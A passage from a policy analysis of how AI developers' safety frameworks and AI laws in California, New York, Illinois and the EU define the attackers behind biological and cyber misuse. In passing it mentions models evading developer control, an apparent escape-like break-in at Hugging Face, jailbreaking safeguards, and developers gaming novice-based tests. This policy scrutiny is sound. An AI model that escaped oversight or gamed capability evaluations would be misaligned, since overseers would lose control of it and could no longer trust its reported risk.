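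Trained people using known weapons, such as Aum Shinrikyo's scientists and the sender of the anthrax letters, fall between OpenAI's two thresholds and between Anthropic's. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers known weapons only when a model connected to laboratory equipment could complete the whole process without human help, in which case the attacker's training would hardly matter.

OpenAI's rule for deciding which dangers to track is one reason for the focus on novices. The harm must be "net new", meaning that it could not have been caused with older tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". This covers a novice using AI to make a weapon that governments have had for decades, but not a state using AI to make the same weapon a little faster, unless AI also lets the state make it much more cheaply or on a larger scale.

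OpenAI's framework has no High or Critical threshold for nuclear weapons. It lists them as an area for further research, which OpenAI would handle in consultation with the U.S. government. This is understandable, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified. But states have the most to gain from AI help with nuclear weapons, so the omission makes states even less prominent among the attackers OpenAI plans for.

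### How many novices, and compared with what

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is no more precise. Righetti's estimates for science graduates show how much this range matters. If the number who try stayed the same, enabling another 0.01% of graduates to do the laboratory work would add one virus release about every 50,000 years, while enabling all of them would add one about every five years.

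The companies also differ in that OpenAI asks whether novices could create a weapon, while Anthropic asks whether they could create or obtain one and deploy it. A model that helped novices make a weapon they couldn't deploy could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Anthropic's CB-1.

OpenAI compares a novice's chance of success with the chance the novice would have had using the tools of 2021, which keeps a series of small improvements from going unnoticed. If each of five successive models raised that chance by 30% over the one before, it would be 3.7 times as high by the fifth. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor would find only a 30% rise each time. But nobody can give volunteers the internet of 2021, so any trial today measures uplift against a somewhat different baseline.

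### From state programmes to well-resourced teams

Anthropic has revised its description of the stronger attacker more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. By early 2026 the threshold referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' documents. Since May 2026 it has referred to a well-resourced team that could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist.

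A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. Of Righetti's tiers, this is closest to the "somewhat capable group", which he doesn't link to a state. Anthropic says it is focusing on the kinds of teams real attackers could plausibly assemble.

The May revision also changed what a model must do to cross the threshold. Previously it had to assist a team, and now it must replace expertise that perhaps only a few hundred people have. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it seems to be more than that, because a model could double a team's chance of success without replacing anyone. The following month, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could materially improve expert teams' chances but had not crossed CB-2. The second judgement would probably have been harder to defend under a threshold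 about assisting such teams.

### How much harm counts

OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. That framework uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

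The casualty figure in the second document is at least 40 times lower, but the descriptions of biological attackers are almost the same. The upper two of the document's three tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds nearly word for word. A model that only "lowers barriers to experts" belongs to the lowest tier.

That is easier to defend if the concern is thousands of deaths than if it is 51. An expert working alone might kill 60 people with a known weapon but have no realistic way to kill thousands. A company that lowers the amount of harm it considers catastrophic should expect more types of attacker and weapon to qualify, and should check whether its tiers still cover them.

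Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and covers legal definitions in separate documents. Its finding that a model has not crossed CB-2 is therefore poor evidence about whether the model could help someone kill 51 people.

### Cyber thresholds without an attacker

OpenAI's cyber thresholds mostly describe the victim's defences. A model reaches the High threshold if it can automate whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if its targets include many well-defended critical systems and it can attack them without human intervention.

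In September 2026, OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model to reach Critical. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Leaving out the attacker makes some sense when the model can do nearly everything, because the user's hacking skills then matter less and the strength of the target's defences becomes a better measure of how difficult the attack is. But the type of attacker still affects which victims they choose, how much damage they want to do and whether they can get access to the model, and a test of the model alone doesn't measure these.

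Attackers may also cause enormous losses without breaking into a well-defended system. The gang that shut down Change Healthcare got in through a system with weak login protection. A model that could break only into systems like that one would not match either of OpenAI's examples for its High threshold. It might still reach the threshold, because the full wording covers anything that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI would have to decide whether enabling thousands of crude attacks meets that description.

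In the second tier of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI uses the same technical language but adds that the help goes to "small organizations", so the assumed attacker is more specific than in the High threshold. If the addition is deliberate, the tier might not cover a model that helped only lone amateurs or only a state.

Other companies' assumptions differ more. Amazon's 2025 cyber threshold does specify an attacker, someone moderately skilled with about an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. Meta's first framework includes large-scale fraud against individuals and companies, which low-skill criminals could commit without attacking a hardened system.

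Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyber capabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that an earlier version described potentially dangerous cyber capabilities without deciding on a threshold, and that the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. No later revision in the policy's changelog restores it. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking abilities, but the policy does not commit the company to adding safeguards if a model reaches a given level.

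Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the additional harm that a model would cause. The same paper notes that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's. For example, a model might automate attacks that only a few states would attempt. If those states could already carry out the attacks, the additional harm might be small. To estimate that harm, Google DeepMind would have to assume an attacker, even though its threshold doesn't name one.

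### Safeguards for the assumed attacker

The assumed attacker also determines which safeguards a company needs. Anthropic uses its ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices with known weapons. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, and employees working for a foreign state, from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard must stop. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that they were more likely to get access from someone who found a general way around the safeguards than from someone who stole the model.

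That reasoning depends on the attackers being novices. If one well-funded team is the main danger, a single theft may be enough, because the team could use the stolen model without any safeguards.

Anthropic therefore recommends stronger protection against theft for CB-2, roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five security levels. RAND designed that level to withstand most operations by a leading cyber-capable institution, the OC4 attacker on its scale. But Anthropic's recommendation is for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following it alone. It promises to protect CB-2 at least as strongly as the existing ASL-3 standard requires, and to apply that protection to more uses of its models. Unless Anthropic does more than it has promised, the team described in the threshold would face security that the company designed to stop weaker attackers.

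### Threat profiles in the American draft guideline

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published the draft guideline NIST AI 800-1 in January 2025. The draft asked each developer to write threat profiles rather than choosing one attacker for all developers. Each profile describes an attacker, the tasks the attacker must complete, how the model helps with those tasks, and the resulting harm. If a criminal group and a state could use the same capability, each should have its own profile.

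Here is how a developer might do this for a model that can find unknown software flaws. The entries are invented.

| | Criminal group | State programme |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Ransom from a large company | Power cuts during a conflict |
| Tasks | Break in, lock files, collect payment | Break into many power companies and stay hidden until needed |
| Present weakness | Has to buy knowledge of new flaws | Has too few specialists for so many targets |
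| Model's help | Supplies a missing skill | Saves specialists' time |
| Harm | Losses at one company and its customers | Losses across a region |
| Useful test | Can people with ordinary hacking skills complete a break-in? | How many more targets can experts handle at once? |

The result of one test would not predict the result of the other. A developer that ran only the first test might find that ordinary hackers still fail and conclude that the model is safe, while the second test could show that the same model lets a team of specialists attack twice as many power companies.

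The list of tasks also shows where a model makes no difference. The institute points out that a model may help with only some steps of the attack chain. Attackers may already have tools that suit them better. Controls on physical materials may limit the real risk more than any feature of the model does.

The institute acknowledges that imitating these attackers is difficult. A developer may lack the time, facilities or specialist knowledge that a real attacker has, and a realistic trial could be dangerous or unethical. The guideline is also voluntary and contains no threshold comparable to High or CB-1, so a developer could profile a state programme well, conclude that its model would help that state, and still release the model.

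### One finding, several verdicts

Suppose a trained team of three biologists with doctorates, working in an ordinary laboratory, has a 20% chance of making a biological weapon. A company finds that its model raises that chance to 40% but doesn't help novices at all. The table shows what the company would have to conclude under each framework.

| Framework | If the weapon is known | If the weapon is novel |
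|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not reached | Not reached |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not reached | Reached if the weapon is highly dangerous and doubling the chance counts as enabling the team |
| OpenAI, legal framework | Lowest tier | Highest tier, on the same conditions as Critical |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Not reached | Reached only if the model replaces a world-leading specialist and the harm could match COVID-19 |
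| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Reached if the team has no more than medium resources and the added harm is severe | Same conditions |
| Meta, 2025 | Possibly reached, since one level covers skilled people with known weapons | Possibly reached |
| Amazon, 2025 | Not reached | Not reached |
| NIST draft | No threshold, but the team needs its own profile | Same |

For a known weapon, the company could report under OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework that its model had reached no biological threshold. Righetti's figures suggest that the added risk could still be substantial. In his baseline, lone attackers would release a virus about 0.0087 times a year. Raising the share of biology PhDs who can do the laboratory work from 20% to 40% would add 0.006 releases a year, an increase of about 70%.

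By the same figures, a model that enabled another 1% of science graduates but no PhDs would increase the total by only about 23%. That model could reach High or CB-1, depending on how the company interprets "meaningful" or "significantly", while the model that adds three times as much risk would reach neither threshold.

This comparison relies on Righetti's assumption that PhDs are ten times as willing to attack as graduates. If they were equally willing, the AI model that helps graduates would add about three times as much risk as the other AI model, and the companies' wording would match the risk better. The case for thresholds about novices therefore depends partly on how willing experts are to attack, which is the least certain number in his analysis.

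A company can be more cautious than the literal wording of its thresholds. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, and Anthropic could add safeguards that its policy doesn't require. But an outsider who hears only that a model "did not reach the threshold" can't tell whether the model helps nobody or helps everyone except novices.

### The argument over lone attackers

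Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the U.S. Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who built the chain model with Sandberg, object to this emphasis. In an article that Mauroni quotes, they write that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model". They think that states, terrorist groups and weapons other than contagious viruses receive too little attention. Chemical weapons, explosives and diseases that don't spread from person to person require different work, so Hersman and Nelson want companies to test for each separately.

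The criticism about attackers is partly right. The frameworks do cover experts and funded teams, but only at the higher thresholds and mainly for novel weapons. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now names a state as the attacker in a biological or chemical threshold.

Their criticism about weapons applies to OpenAI. Its thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, but it prioritises biological tests and uses the results as indicators for both, because biological weapons could do more harm. Aum's record suggests that this is risky, since an assessor who judged the group's chemical ability by its failed biological work would have badly underestimated it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold for explosives, though the Oklahoma City bombers built their bomb without AI.

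Mauroni doubts that any of these attackers is likely to use AI for a biological weapon. He suggests that a disturbed loner would simply buy a rifle, and argues that states with biological weapons could manage with the ones they have. He also challenges those who warn about terrorist groups to name one with such ambitions. That is a fair challenge to anyone who claims an attack is imminent, but a less convincing reason to ignore terrorist groups, because few people outside Aum knew of its biological programme until after the Tokyo attack.

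The main defence of focusing on novices is Righetti's point that the least capable attackers have the most to gain from AI. Companies also have a practical reason to focus on novices, who are easier than states to stop with filters and identity checks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasoned similarly when it limited its assumed attacker to one that private guards could reasonably be expected to defeat.

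A small gain can still matter more when it goes to a capable attacker, because the added harm also depends on how often people attack and how much damage each success does:

added harm = attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per success

If novices attack 100 times as often as organised groups, and a model raises a novice's chance of success by five percentage points and a group's by one, the model adds 500 successful novice attacks for every successful group attack it adds. Groups would account for more of the added harm only if each of their successes did over 500 times as much damage as a novice's.

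Whether that is plausible depends on the weapon. Righetti assumes that an epidemic kills the same number of people whoever starts it, so with these figures the novices would add nearly all the harm. But with a weapon that doesn't spread, the attacker has to produce enough to reach every victim. If a novice's success killed 60 people, a group would need to kill more than 30,000 to add more harm. The U.S. Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large attack of this kind, which Righetti considers beyond lone attackers, would kill at least four times that many.

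Hersman and Nelson's two complaints are therefore connected. A company that tests mainly for contagious viruses has some reason to worry most about novices, at least if it accepts Righetti's assumption about epidemics. If it added tests for other weapons, it would also have to reconsider which attacker it assumes.

They propose partnerships in which governments would tell companies more about real states and terrorist groups, and would learn more about AI models in return. Mauroni doesn't expect this to happen. Part of the idea has a precedent in nuclear security, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives plant operators the sensitive details of their assumed attacker in restricted documents.

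## Which attacker AI laws assume

OpenAI and Anthropic both specify a type of attacker in their biological thresholds. Most of the laws that apply to these companies specify only how much harm counts and what role the model must play in it. The laws' wording still covers some attackers and excludes others, sometimes unexpectedly.

### Harm, conduct and attacker in each law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 more explicitly assumed a novice attacker for mass-casualty weapons, by referring to "non-experts". It did not specify a user for cyberattacks or for models that could evade human control through deception.

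California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have covered weapons that caused mass casualties, whoever made them, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It would have covered such a cyberattack even if the model had only given a person precise instructions for it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026.

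SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in two parts, both of which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will "materially contribute" to harm above the casualty or dollar threshold in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
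- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the amount of harm and the model's conduct as alternatives, but the statute's definition of catastrophic risk requires both. So a model that helped someone build a truck bomb like the one in Oklahoma City would probably fall outside the definition, however many people died, because an ordinary explosive isn't one of the listed weapons and the bomber would be supervising the model's work.

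New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition as California's law. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one much closer to California's. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word, although developers there don't have to publish a safety framework until 2028.

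In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard. State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). There was no comparable federal law when Pritzker signed the bill. According to the Daily Herald, he blamed Congress and the president for being unwilling to pass one.

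The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it gives no casualty or dollar figure. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the act, mentions ways in which "barriers to entry can be lowered" for weapons and in which models can enable hacking, but it names no attacker. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives more detail. It is part of a code of practice that independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary.

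| Law | Harm that counts | What the model must do | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Serious risk to security, the economy or public health | Make weapons easier to obtain, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade control | Novice for weapons, otherwise unnamed |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage by some routes | Cause or materially enable the harm | Unnamed |
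| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident | Give expert-level help with a weapon, act without supervision or evade control | Unnamed |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale | Make attacks much easier or much more harmful, among other risks | "Malicious actors" |

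### Who receives the expert-level assistance

Executive Order 14110 described the person who gets help with a weapon. SB 53 instead refers to "expert-level assistance", which most naturally means help as good as an expert's, whoever receives it. On that reading, a novice, a biologist with a doctorate and a state laboratory could all receive expert-level assistance from the same model.

The phrase "expert-level" is still ambiguous, because it could refer to who would normally give the help or to how advanced the help is. A biologist who teaches a beginner routine laboratory technique is an expert giving elementary help. In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI seemed to help novices most with cell culture, a routine task. If "expert-level" means advanced, a model could give a novice exactly the help they need without meeting the definition. The same model might meet it by answering a specialist's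 difficult question, even if the answer only saves the specialist an afternoon.

SB 53 also does not specify which expert it means. In court, witnesses would probably disagree as widely as the chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic did.

The model must contribute materially to the deaths or injuries as well as give expert-level assistance. A developer could accept that its model gives excellent advice and still argue, with some support from the 2025 laboratory trial, that novices who follow the advice mostly fail. That argument would be weaker for people with laboratory experience. So although the definition mentions neither novices nor skilled individuals, the developer's best defence in cases involving novices may leave it more exposed in cases involving skilled individuals.

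SB 53's exception for public information raises a similar difficulty. The law excludes risks from information that a model outputs if people can get it in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A specialist can find and understand a paper in an academic journal, but a novice may not know that the paper exists. If a model explains the paper in plain English, the facts are public but the form is new. The exception seems easier to apply when the attacker is a specialist, who would have understood the original.

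It also covers only information. If a model works out why one person's experiment failed, no public source contains a substantially similar answer. Because the alternative source can't be a foundation model, a developer can't rely on a competitor's chatbot having already given the same answer. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools serves much the same purpose.

### Attacks that a person supervises

A model's help with weapons counts even if a person directs every step, but a cyberattack counts only if the attacker has the model carry it out without meaningful human supervision.

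Read literally, the rule's definition could cover a novice's ransomware attack but not an experienced gang's, even if both did the same damage to the same company. The gang would probably watch the model, correct its mistakes and decide when to lock the victim's files. A novice who doesn't understand the work may have little choice but to give the model a goal and leave it running.

In the espionage campaign that used Claude, people intervened at a few decisive points. A similar campaign that destroyed $2 billion worth of data would fall outside the definition if those few interventions counted as "meaningful".

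There is a respectable argument for reading SB 53 more broadly, so that a criminal's supervision doesn't count as meaningful. This reading strains the words, because the statute refers to "human" supervision and doesn't distinguish between honest and criminal humans. But the act's opening findings mention catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and give AI-enabled hacking as an example, and the act directs that its text "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". A judge might therefore adopt the broader reading, since the legislature can hardly have wanted attackers to escape the definition by supervising their tools.

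Judges in the other two states would have less to support that conclusion. The equivalent finding in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omits malicious uses and hacking, and Illinois's act has no findings between its title and its definitions. Courts in the three states could therefore reach different conclusions from the same definition, despite the hope of a single national standard.

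The amount of supervision required is also unclear. Someone who types a single instruction and comes back a week later probably hasn't supervised the AI, but someone who reads a progress report every morning might have, even if they never change the plan. Developers can't easily predict which their customers will do, and an attacker who wanted to save time could quickly switch from one to the other.

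SB 53 also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. This provision probably does not apply when a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, because the model is then doing what its user wants, and the user is the one who has evaded the developer's control. If every successful trick counted, nearly all misuse would qualify, and the legislature would have had little need to describe weapons and unsupervised cyberattacks separately.

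SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk could cover harm caused by a model acting alone, even if no person intended it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks like both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from a developer's control, although its known harm was far below either of the law's thresholds. A similar incident that caused more than $1 billion of damage could meet the definition.

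### States and very rare attackers

SB 53's definition doesn't list who counts as an attacker, which suggests that anyone can. Its exception for "lawful activity of the federal government" supports this reading, because when a legislature expressly exempts one government, courts usually infer that it didn't mean to exempt others. By that logic, the definition can include attacks by foreign states and unlawful acts by American agencies.

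The definition also covers risks from a developer's "storage" of a model. Storing a model does little harm unless someone steals it or it escapes, so the word fits theft well, and states are the most capable of stealing one.

SB 53's requirement that the model materially contribute to the harm is more likely to exclude states. A state programme with a 90% chance of killing 60 people without AI might have a 92% chance with it. The developer could argue that the state would almost certainly have succeeded anyway. A prosecutor could answer that the state's scientists used the model every day and that it saved them a year. SB 53 leaves the courts to decide whether saving time is a material contribution to a death. The prosecutor's case would be much easier if the model had let the state kill 6,000 people instead of 60.

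Under New York's act, a large developer may claim that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. This allows the developer to bring up the attacker even though the definition never mentions one. The act doesn't specify when the claim should succeed.

The words "foreseeable and material risk" matter most for attackers who are capable but very rare. In American negligence law, a kind of harm can be foreseeable even if it is unlikely on any given day. After Aum Shinrikyo and September 11, a developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee an organised group seeking mass casualties. The original RAISE Act was narrower. While it was still a bill, Future of Privacy Forum reported that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Harm from a rare attacker would probably not have met that test.

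"Material" is harder to interpret. It could refer to how likely the harm is, or to how important the risk is given the size of the harm. Suppose a model creates a 1% yearly chance that a novice kills 60 people and a 0.01% yearly chance that a state kills 100,000. The novice's attack is 100 times as likely, but the state's accounts for about 17 times as many expected deaths (10 a year, compared with 0.6).

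Courts could borrow the meaning of "material" from U.S. securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court said that whether a possible future event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If courts read SB 53 the same way, a very rare attack by a state could count as a material risk if its harm were large enough. Courts don't have to follow *Basic*, though, because it dealt with what companies must tell investors about a merger, which is a different matter from public safety.

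It is also unclear whether developers may judge each type of attacker separately. If each of the four types added a 0.4% yearly chance of catastrophe, a developer might call each one immaterial. The yearly chance that at least one succeeded would be about 1.6%, which is harder to dismiss. SB 53 refers to a risk from the developer's activities, not from a particular attacker, which seems to favour adding the risks together.

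### Two scenarios under SB 53

In the biological scenario, an attacker follows a model's advice and releases a known agent, killing 60 people. The advice is as good as a specialist's, and nothing similar is public.

In the cyber scenario, an attacker uses a model to break into a software supplier that thousands of companies depend on, destroying data and stealing money worth $2 billion. The novice gives the model a goal and lets it run unattended for a week, while the other three attackers approve each important step.

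"Covered" in the table means that SB 53 would probably treat the danger as a catastrophic risk.

| Attacker | Biological release | Words it turns on | Attack on a supplier | Words it turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Covered, if the novice could really use the advice | "Expert-level assistance"; "materially contribute" | Covered | "No meaningful human oversight" |
| Skilled individual | Covered, if the advice supplied something the attacker lacked | "Materially contribute" | Probably not covered | "Meaningful" |
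| Organised group | Covered, unless such groups are too rare to count | "Foreseeable and material" | Probably not covered | "Meaningful" |
| State programme | Doubtful, if the state could have done it anyway | "Materially contribute" | Probably not covered | "Meaningful" |

No court is known to have tested any of these eight readings. The reading of the novice's cyberattack is the most certain, because leaving a model alone for a week is close to the plain meaning of the text. The readings of the state's biological attack and the three supervised cyberattacks are the least certain. They would change if a judge decided that saving time is a material contribution or that a criminal's supervision doesn't count.

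Whether the definition covers a cyberattack also depends on how closely the attacker supervises the model, which can vary within each type of attacker. If the organised group let its model run unsupervised for a week, its attack would be covered too. As models become more reliable, skilled attackers will have less reason to supervise them, so more of their attacks may fall within the definition without any change to the law.

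It is also unclear exactly which losses count toward the $2 billion. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", so destroyed data could count even if no machine was damaged. A fall in the victim's share price doesn't count. The statute doesn't mention lost sales, which made up most of the cost when Jaguar Land Rover stopped production. The exclusion of share prices could imply that other financial losses count, or it may only remove shares, which are themselves intangible property, from the definition.

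SB 53 also does not define a "single incident". One break-in at a supplier probably qualifies, but thousands of separate break-ins by copies of a model following the same instruction might not.

### Developers still choose the attacker

A law can define catastrophic risk broadly and still let developers test for only some of the attackers that definition covers. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses the thresholds and can set them for novice attackers only.

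If a model helped trained biologists use a known weapon but didn't help novices, the company that made it might report that the model had reached none of its biological thresholds. The biologists' attack would probably be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but the law requires the company to publish only a summary of the assessments that the company's own framework calls for.

California mainly checks this by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company announced that its model posed no such risk, the state attorney general could point to the biologists and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The company would reply that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which is a defence under the act. If it had announced only that the model "reached no threshold", the statement would be true, and the attorney general would have to show that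 it was still misleading.

California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" its thresholds, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A New York regulator could reasonably argue that a detailed description has to include the attacker the developer assumes.

Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own framework. An auditor could find that a company had carefully tested for misuse by novices, as its framework promised, but have no legal standard for saying that it should also have tested for misuse by experts.

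### A different answer in Europe

The EU code treats the supervised cyberattacks differently. Companies that sign it must always assess the risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For both, they must consider whether the model could significantly lower "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increase the "potential impact achieved".

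Lower barriers mainly concern people who couldn't carry out the attack before, such as novices, while greater impact concerns those who already could, including states. Righetti draws a similar distinction between spreading existing skills and raising the maximum harm. SB 53 has only one test for contribution, and AI help to a state that could already cause 60 deaths may not meet it.

The European code doesn't require the model to act alone. If a gang used the model to attack a supplier but approved every step, the company might therefore have to assess that risk in Europe but not in California. The European assessment would also have to cover a state's attack if the model significantly increased the damage.

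The European code refers to "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which leaves a gap for attacks like the one on Change Healthcare, which was large in its effects but not very sophisticated. California's SB 53 does not require sophistication, so a crude attack by an unsupervised model might count there, but whether it counts in Europe would be arguable.

Companies must also write scenarios for each risk. The code lists the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among the possible sources of risk they should consider. To consider these properly, a company would have to estimate how many novices, groups and states might use its model and what they want, as well as test what the model can do.

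When a company tests its model, it must be at least as good at getting results from it as the attackers in its scenario. A company can easily match a novice but may be unable to match a state, which could spend far longer than the two weeks the UK AI Security Institute's specialists spent getting better results from one model. The rule could therefore encourage companies to choose weaker attackers. However, companies must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for treating the risk as acceptable, so an official could ask why the scenario included only novices.

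The code describes one attacker precisely, but only for model theft. Companies must plan for a non-state team roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The team has major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. It is nearly the same as the OC3 gang on RAND's scale. Companies must also consider insiders and any other attackers they expect.

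No equivalent description exists for the person who misuses a model after its release. The drafters evidently thought a company needs to know whom to keep out before it can design its security, but it is less clear why a company could judge misuse without similar information.

### Whether a law should name the attacker

The strongest reason for a law to name an attacker is that companies' assessments would become comparable. Suppose one company reports that its model doubled a novice's chance of success, from 1% to 2%, and another reports that its model raised an organised group's chance from 45% to 50%. A legislator can't tell whether either model is more dangerous than the other. If the law required both companies to test their models with both kinds of attacker, the legislator could compare the results.

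Specifying the attacker in law would also make enforcement easier. Auditors in Illinois could check whether a company had tested against the required attackers, and companies would know in advance what regulators expected. Nuclear operators already work under such a rule, the design basis threat, which describes the attackers they must defend against.

But a law's assumption about the attacker can quickly go out of date. For weapons, the 2023 executive order specified non-experts as the attackers. By June 2026, Anthropic thought one of its models could materially help well-resourced expert teams, and a test based on the order's wording wouldn't have measured that. The user's expertise may matter even less when a model can run a whole cyberattack alone.

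Legislatures are slow to revise such definitions. Starting in 2027, a California state department must recommend yearly updates to several terms in SB 53, such as "frontier model", but not to "catastrophic risk". New York and Illinois will require annual reports that can recommend changes to any part of their laws, with the first due in 2028 and 2029.

Companies could also design their models around the attacker named in the law. If the law specified a novice, a developer might train its model to refuse questions that sound like a beginner's but answer the same questions when they are phrased in technical language. The model would pass the test but still help a biologist, or a novice who had learned to write like one. Attackers could also read the law, whereas the details of the nuclear design basis threat are restricted.

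These objections are persuasive against a statute that specifies one attacker, but much weaker against requiring companies to disclose the attackers they assume. A law could require every assessment to state the attacker's training, number of people, budget and time, and to report separate results for at least a novice and an expert team. Regulators could put the exact attacker descriptions in guidance and revise them as models change. Companies could still test other attackers, and a model acting alone would need its own assessment.

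Such a rule wouldn't establish how likely each attacker is to try, which companies know little about. But a company that reported a model had reached no threshold would have to say which attackers it had tested for. New York's act includes a section on rulemaking authority, so its new AI office might be able to ask for this without another law.
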